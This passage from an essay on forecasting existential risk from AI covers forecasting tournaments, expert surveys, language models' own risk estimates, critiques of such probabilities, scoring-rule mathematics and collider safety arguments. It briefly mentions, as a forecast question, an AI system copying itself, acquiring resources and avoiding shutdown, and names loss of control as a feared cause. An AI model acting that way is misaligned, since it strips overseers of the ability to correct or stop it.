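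Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. These scores may not be a good reason to trust the lower estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had discussed forecasts with one another for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

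The experts weren't a representative sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

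The discussions changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, especially about distant dates, where they ran little risk of being embarrassingly wrong. As support, the researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried others were. The pattern of long-range forecasts is weak evidence, since anyone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would forecast little of it for the near future. Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued in written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback.

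### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with far more discussion, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. It found the worried experts through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, online discussion and video calls, and the median worried expert spent 31.

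They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a prosperous population wouldn't count. At the start, the sceptics' median was 0.10% and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried experts had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

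The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. The gap was also smaller for a less extreme outcome. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of a catastrophe from 0.1%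 to 1%, still far below 25%. If there was no such finding by 2030, the worried group would become less worried. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low. Some of this agreement must come from the wider range of outcomes, but timing clearly matters too. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

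The groups also started from different general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Choosing between these starting points resembles the dam engineer's choice between counting all dams and counting only old ones, except that here no sensor was going to provide more evidence within eight weeks.

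The lack of movement may also be partly typical of adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of the scholars who had taken part in one clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

### Surveys of experts

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the high ones pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with the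 tournament's 3% by 2100.

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The answers about AI progress were less consistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, it's hard to attach much meaning to the difference between 5% and 10%.

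Critics mainly question who answered the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organiser, AI Impacts, invited about 20,000 researchers, so only around 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk, and that in some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually surpass people at every task. The question behind the 5% figure didn't include that assumption. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their answers. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, guessed that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

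Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, and that respondents from four newly added publication venues held similar opinions to the rest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The survey's checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule one out, because within every group, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply than unworried ones. In the most extreme case, none of the non-respondents would have said 5% or more, and only about 7% of those invited would hold that view, instead of half. Nothing suggests the bias is anywhere near that large.

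The expert panels of 2026 mostly ask about smaller disasters and nearer dates. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts' mean estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if no one took new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean was 21.5%. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses. A few high answers can raise a mean, and Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not frequencies.

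In May and June 2026, LEAP used a much higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave nearly the same outcome a 12% chance, without any condition on the pace of progress. So expert medians don't seem to have risen as the technology advanced, though the two panels had different members.

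Conditional questions like these are useful because readers can check which condition has come true. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted safeguards and the screening of DNA orders became mandatory. The median respondent didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the researchers tested this, they found that models already had.

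### Asking the AI models

In November 2026 a psychologist asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, word for word, that the AI researchers had answered, putting it to each model five times and averaging its answers (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the researchers. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

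This agreement is weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be, because the models learn from largely overlapping text. That text probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters. Developers may also train their models to answer such questions in similar ways. Kauk concludes that the 10% estimate is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

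A formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates have errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the models' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 241 answers divides the variance by 241. Averaging only halves the variance when ρ = 0.5, so the 241 models are then worth about two independent ones. The 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true correlation. The models' narrow spread doesn't show that their average is accurate, because an error they all share doesn't make their answers differ. The same applies to human experts who have read the same books and go to the same meetings.

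Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model giving 7% at the cheap end and 13.2% at the expensive end. Models also gave wider ranges when they reasoned for longer, though their best guesses hardly changed. The more capable models' estimates may reflect information about their own abilities that the other models lack, or these models may just have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding the published estimates from a model's training data.

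### What the disagreement means

In theory, it is odd for the worried experts and the sceptics to disagree so much. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same priors, and who have common knowledge of each other's final probabilities and rationality, must end up with the same probability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The adversarial collaboration also suggests that priors differ, since the groups understood each other's arguments but had different ideas of what usually happens. The gap shows that their shared evidence doesn't settle the probability, even to within a factor of a hundred. It doesn't show that either side is careless or that the right answer lies in the middle.

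The spread between people's best guesses also leaves out each person's uncertainty about their own guess. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across LEAP's questions about AI, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation, and the uncertainty that individual experts expressed accounted for the other half. Experts who all say 10% may therefore still be very unsure.

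No method of averaging removes the problem. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' final figures, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. Even someone who gives the worried group only a one in ten chance of being right gets a weighted mean of 2.1%, nearly eighteen times the sceptics' estimate. A track record would help to choose the weights, but experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 tournament questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

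People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree about what to do. When the tournament's participants divided an imaginary $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

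## Whether an extinction forecast can be justified and checked

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait for the sceptics and the worried experts to agree. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it also shouldn't weigh the drawbacks of restrictions against either group's estimate of the risk, or an average of the two, because nobody can justify or check these estimates.

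Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to estimating the probability of extinction. They accept academic forecasting and companies' use of forecasts for their own decisions, and they agree that better evidence might one day make extinction forecasts good enough for public policy. They hold governments to a stricter standard because governments force people to comply. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the people the policy would disadvantage. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for instance, it would owe an explanation to the companies and people who would have benefited from them.

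### Where a justification could come from

People usually justify a probability by pointing to past cases. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Some have suggested comparing extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

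A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Asteroids are again the best example, because physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it to the brain, but their assumptions are much less well supported, and the result can't be used to predict whether people could control such a system.

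That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the least worried quarter of superforecasters said. Participants' written explanations contained few quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally wiping out humanity.

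The argument about past cases is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, and some forecasters do give their reasons. An official could show the public Carlsmith's six premises and defend the probability assigned to each. But she couldn't show that a reasonable person must accept 40% for premise 5 rather than 4%. So a lot depends on how strong a justification the state needs, which is a question of political philosophy rather than forecasting.

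Even a well-justified number might not help much if officials can't interpret it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

### Whose values the numbers carry

In an earlier criticism of the field's methods, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that its most influential texts take a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three uncommon views: that technologically enhanced successors to humans could have far better lives than ours, that the total amount of well-being is what matters, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh effects on people alive now. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe even if it lived sustainably and fairly for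 a billion years without major technological progress. Someone who would be happy with that future wouldn't count it as a catastrophe, and would therefore estimate a lower probability of existential catastrophe from the same facts.

Later definitions refer to humanity's "potential" or to "expected value" without specifying what is valuable. In their 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp say this can hide the values instead of removing them. They worry that personal intuitions and unusual moral preferences are "made to appear objective by numbers". Their main example is Ord, who ranks AI as the largest risk, partly because of a survey of AI researchers, which Cremer and Kemp consider weak evidence. He recommends research on making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp think people with other values might well draw the opposite conclusion from the same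 ranking.

Cremer and Kemp also object to how few people make these judgements. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of the money. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but think it dangerous to rely on a single view when so much is uncertain.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism of definitions applies less to forecasts of extinction alone. The 2022 tournament defined extinction by the number of survivors, which doesn't depend on a theory of value. They also recommend studying extinction separately from the ethics of the far future. But a clear definition doesn't affect who makes the forecasts, and the tournament's experts weren't a representative group either.

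Distrusting the numbers evidently doesn't settle which policy a government should choose, since the two pairs of critics fear opposite mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that inflated numbers will lead governments to restrict AI, while Cremer and Kemp complain that the field rarely considers bans and moratoriums.

### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

A forecaster's track record might justify a forecast that nobody can justify directly. Researchers measure track records with scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster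 gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. Lower is better on both scores. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens.

Both rules reward honest forecasts. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is due to chance, and the second is the penalty for reporting q instead of p. For rare events this penalty is tiny. Reporting 1% when the true probability is one in a million adds only 0.0001 to the expected score.

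Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that track records can't reveal who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1. F reports each probability exactly, and G does the same except that it never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need to forecast about a hundred million events to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

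The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get easier questions or better luck. A perfect forecaster's Brier score typically varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next, while G's floor worsens G's score by an average of only 0.0000003 per question.

If F and G answer the *same* questions, most of the luck in their scores cancels out. They give identical answers whenever the true probability is above 1%, so their scores can differ only on rarer events. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, F's score is better by (ε − p)² on average. With p uniform between 0 and ε, this averages ε²/3, or about 0.000033.

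The actual gap varies from question to question. If the event doesn't happen, F gains a little. If it does, G gains about 2(ε − p), having given it the higher probability. The variance of the gap is therefore roughly the average of p × 4(ε − p)², which is ε³/3. After n such questions, F's expected lead is nε²/3, with a standard deviation of √(nε³/3). F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

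n = 1.645² × (ε³/3) / (ε²/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε ≈ 810

When the questions' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one in a hundred is below 1%, so F and G need about 81,000 questions. The same reasoning with the logarithmic score gives about 10.8/ε, or 1,100 rare questions.

| Questions needed | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
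| Same events, any probability | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

The first row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's figures because it includes constant factors that they left out. All the numbers are approximate and are based on the assumption that the events are independent. In the last row, about five out of 1,000 such events happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

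This kind of overestimation is detectable, at least in theory, and larger errors are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how we could choose between a forecaster who puts extinction from AI at 1% and one who says one in a million. If the first forecaster also gave 1% to other one-in-a-million events, about 300 questions would expose the error, because if each event really had a 1% probability, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. If the forecaster instead never gave a probability below one in 10,000, it would take around 100,000 questions about events even rarer than that.

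A standard way to check forecasters is to compare them on shared questions. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, for example, gives a way to estimate the difference between two forecasters' scores as results come in, without assumptions about how the outcomes arise. But tournaments are usually small. In a simulation for *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a perfect forecaster and a noisy one answered the same questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a statistical test found a significant difference less than half the time. With 50 questions and the highest noise level, the noisy forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time.

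A more serious problem is that skill at forecasting other events may not transfer to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record is no reason to believe the announcement. A forecaster could show skill with small probabilities by answering a thousand questions about coups and bank failures, but extinction from AI may be too different for those results to count for much.

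### Reasons to suspect inflated numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among those who work on AI safety. The forecasting community also overlaps with the effective altruism movement. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way.

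They also think scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster so heavily for saying 0% about something that happens that, they argue, an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of her range. But as they note in a footnote, she gets the best expected score by reporting the *mean* of the range. If she thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she should report about 1%. Although that is a hundred times the lower figure, it is the right single number for her state of knowledge, for the same reason that the mean was the right summary of Bates's simulated products.

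They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and set them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a reasonable rule for politics, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which gave some evidence on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On three other AI tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading,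 superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

Multiplying these figures together implies that superforecasters gave all four results about a 1 in 32,000 chance, and experts about 1 in 500. But multiplying them makes both groups look worse than they were, because rapid progress in AI would raise scores on all four tests at once. For the same reason, the four questions are weaker evidence of who forecasts better than four unrelated questions would be.

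Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts in a subject are usually worse at forecasting it, so anyone who uses the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. The similar accuracy of the two groups weakens that advice.

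Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Decades before the tournament, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts of changes of leader, policy or economic indicators. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), those experts also had trouble beating simple extrapolation. The tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than those of individuals, but they didn't clearly beat the rule that extends the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result doesn't provide a better way to estimate the risk of human extinction, because there is no trend in human extinctions to extend.

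The most important finding for existential risk is that participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Governments therefore can't use this record to choose between the worried and unworried participants. Accuracy and good judgement about extinction may still be related, because 38 questions measure individual skill poorly. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

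Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, on which forecasters can build a relevant track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead, but notes that nobody yet knows how to extend the method to long-range questions. The milestones also need to be meaningful. On Metaculus, over 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams, which they thought was a poor indicator of AI's effects on the world.

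### Rewarding agreement

For distant dates, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which organisers divide forecasters with good track records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully do best by researching it carefully too.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) when this should work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all win by answering zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does careful research, they can win only by doing careful research too. This assumes that careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

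In a more general version of the argument, each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth. Her signal is then her best guess both of the truth and of the others' average, so she reports it. But if every signal is too high by the same amount, each forecaster still does best by reporting hers, the groups still agree, and their scores are as good as before. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't detect an error that all the forecasters share, though it can motivate them to work harder.

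Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the two prize groups did about equally well, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel was slightly less accurate than the group rewarded for accuracy.

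This is good evidence that the method can replace ordinary scoring for short-range questions, but those questions had two advantages over questions about extinction, plenty of evidence to research and a panel of people known to forecast such things well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction from AI. They also point out that participants in future tournaments could copy the medians from 2022, which would make the forecasts agree more without making them more accurate.

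Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest a wider use, including scoring judgements about the effects of policies. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from p(doom) alone. Comparing forecasts for worlds with and without the policy can be misleading. A forecaster who is sure that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths in worlds with mandates, because governments impose them when an epidemic is bad. Karger, Monrad and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to suppose that the government introduced a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. They used the answers to rank 13 American policies by their estimated effect on COVID-19 deaths. Asking the same question about an AI policy would address what a government needs to know, but there would be no good way to check the answers.

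### Deciding without a number

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor describe the risk as possibly "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. Numbers let others keep a record of who was wrong. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers and politicians contradicted each other, Metaculus's combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This example supports using numbers to forecast wars a few months ahead, but the case for accountability is weaker when the outcome won't be known for decades.

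Numbers can also reveal contradictions straight away, and Hickman's own example contains one. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

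Another reply is that doubt about risk estimates also weakens the case against precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is small, and if AI did cause a catastrophe, it would harm many people who had never agreed to take that risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions, though someone must still judge whether the chance is that high.

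Declining to regulate also involves a judgement about the risk. Suppose a hypothetical rule would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of a $100 trillion disaster this century by a fifth. It is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5%, since a fifth of 0.5% of $100 trillion is $100 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower. It might instead reject the rule because it can't justify the cost to those who would pay, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. But governments sometimes impose restrictions while experts disagree enormously. The US paused funding for influenza research while Fouchier and his critics were still disputing the danger.

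Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader agreed, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A cheap measure with other benefits may pass both tests. An expensive one may be worth having only if the risk is high, so the government has to decide which estimates to take seriously. If the disaster in the example were the existential catastrophe that the sceptics put at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20%, the rule would be well worth the money, but only if the worried experts were right.

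## When the argument behind a small probability is wrong

Fouchier calculated that a virus would escape from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. His critics disputed particular steps of the calculation. But even a reader who finds no mistake in it should doubt the answer, because careful scientists make mistakes far more often than once in 33 billion years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) expressed this doubt as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*.

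### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The figure in the report is really P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. A government needs to know P(X), which also covers the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

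Ord and colleagues imagine an argument that looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also assume that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, and again choose one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−6

This probability is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. The probability would be almost the same if the report had called the catastrophe impossible.

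Suppose another team reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which also has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. That possibility adds 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^−9 to the original one in a billion, so the total falls to about two in a billion. But the two teams may share a mistaken belief about physics. A one in 10,000 chance of this would add 10^−4 × 10^−3 = 10^−7, bringing the total to about one in ten million. More arguments that depend on the same belief wouldn't reduce that added risk.

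### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish doubt about a model from doubt about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because the background theory may be wrong too, or somebody may have slipped in the arithmetic. They divide A into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems, though not for the orbits of electrons.

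Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory omitted the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

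Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields to estimate how common such errors are. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

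These rates are only a loose guide to P(not A). Most of the errors in the 11% were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion. Anyone who counts them as flaws has to use a lower P(X|not A), because a rounding error in a safety argument doesn't make a collider dangerous. Retractions more often involve errors that matter, but many seriously flawed papers are never retracted.

### Strangelets and the Moon

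Particle colliders are the main test case, because physicists have given unusually careful arguments that they are safe. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashes gold nuclei together. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and grow until it consumed the Earth.

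Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical reasons to doubt every step of this story. They also noted that cosmic rays, which include fast nuclei from space, have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon without destroying it. From this they derived upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's ten-year life. In their original version, the bounds ranged from about 2 in 10 billion with the least cautious assumptions to about 1 in 10,000 with the most cautious. They described even the weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

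Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that nobody sane would find a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed at what had gone wrong. On the most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were practically certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. More generally, if the chance of a disaster at RHIC is p, the chance that the Moon has survived is about

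e^(−10,000p)

If p is close to 1, the Moon's chance of surviving is so small that its survival practically rules out such a disaster. If p is 1/10,000, that chance is e^−1, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues dropped the reassuring remark and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also refined the calculation, which made the weakest bound 1 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that a risk that large would mean an expected 60,000 deaths among the six billion people then alive. Three other physicists had derived a bound of 2 in 100 million for the ten years and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that period their bound would allow one expected destruction of the Earth.

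Kent stressed that these were bounds, not estimates. The true risk is zero if current theory is right. The bounds also rest on assumptions about strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that the Moon would provide no useful limit if only gold collisions could produce strangelets and always left them at rest. They said their case for safety ultimately relied on theory, and that the assumptions under which the bounds would fail didn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Kent warned against treating the theory and the bounds as independent arguments, because a mistake in the theory could also undermine the bounds.

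Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper that gave the bound of 2 in 100 million. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over 100,000 times the bound. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored the anthropic shadow. When they corrected for this, the conclusion still held, and they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

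### Black holes at CERN

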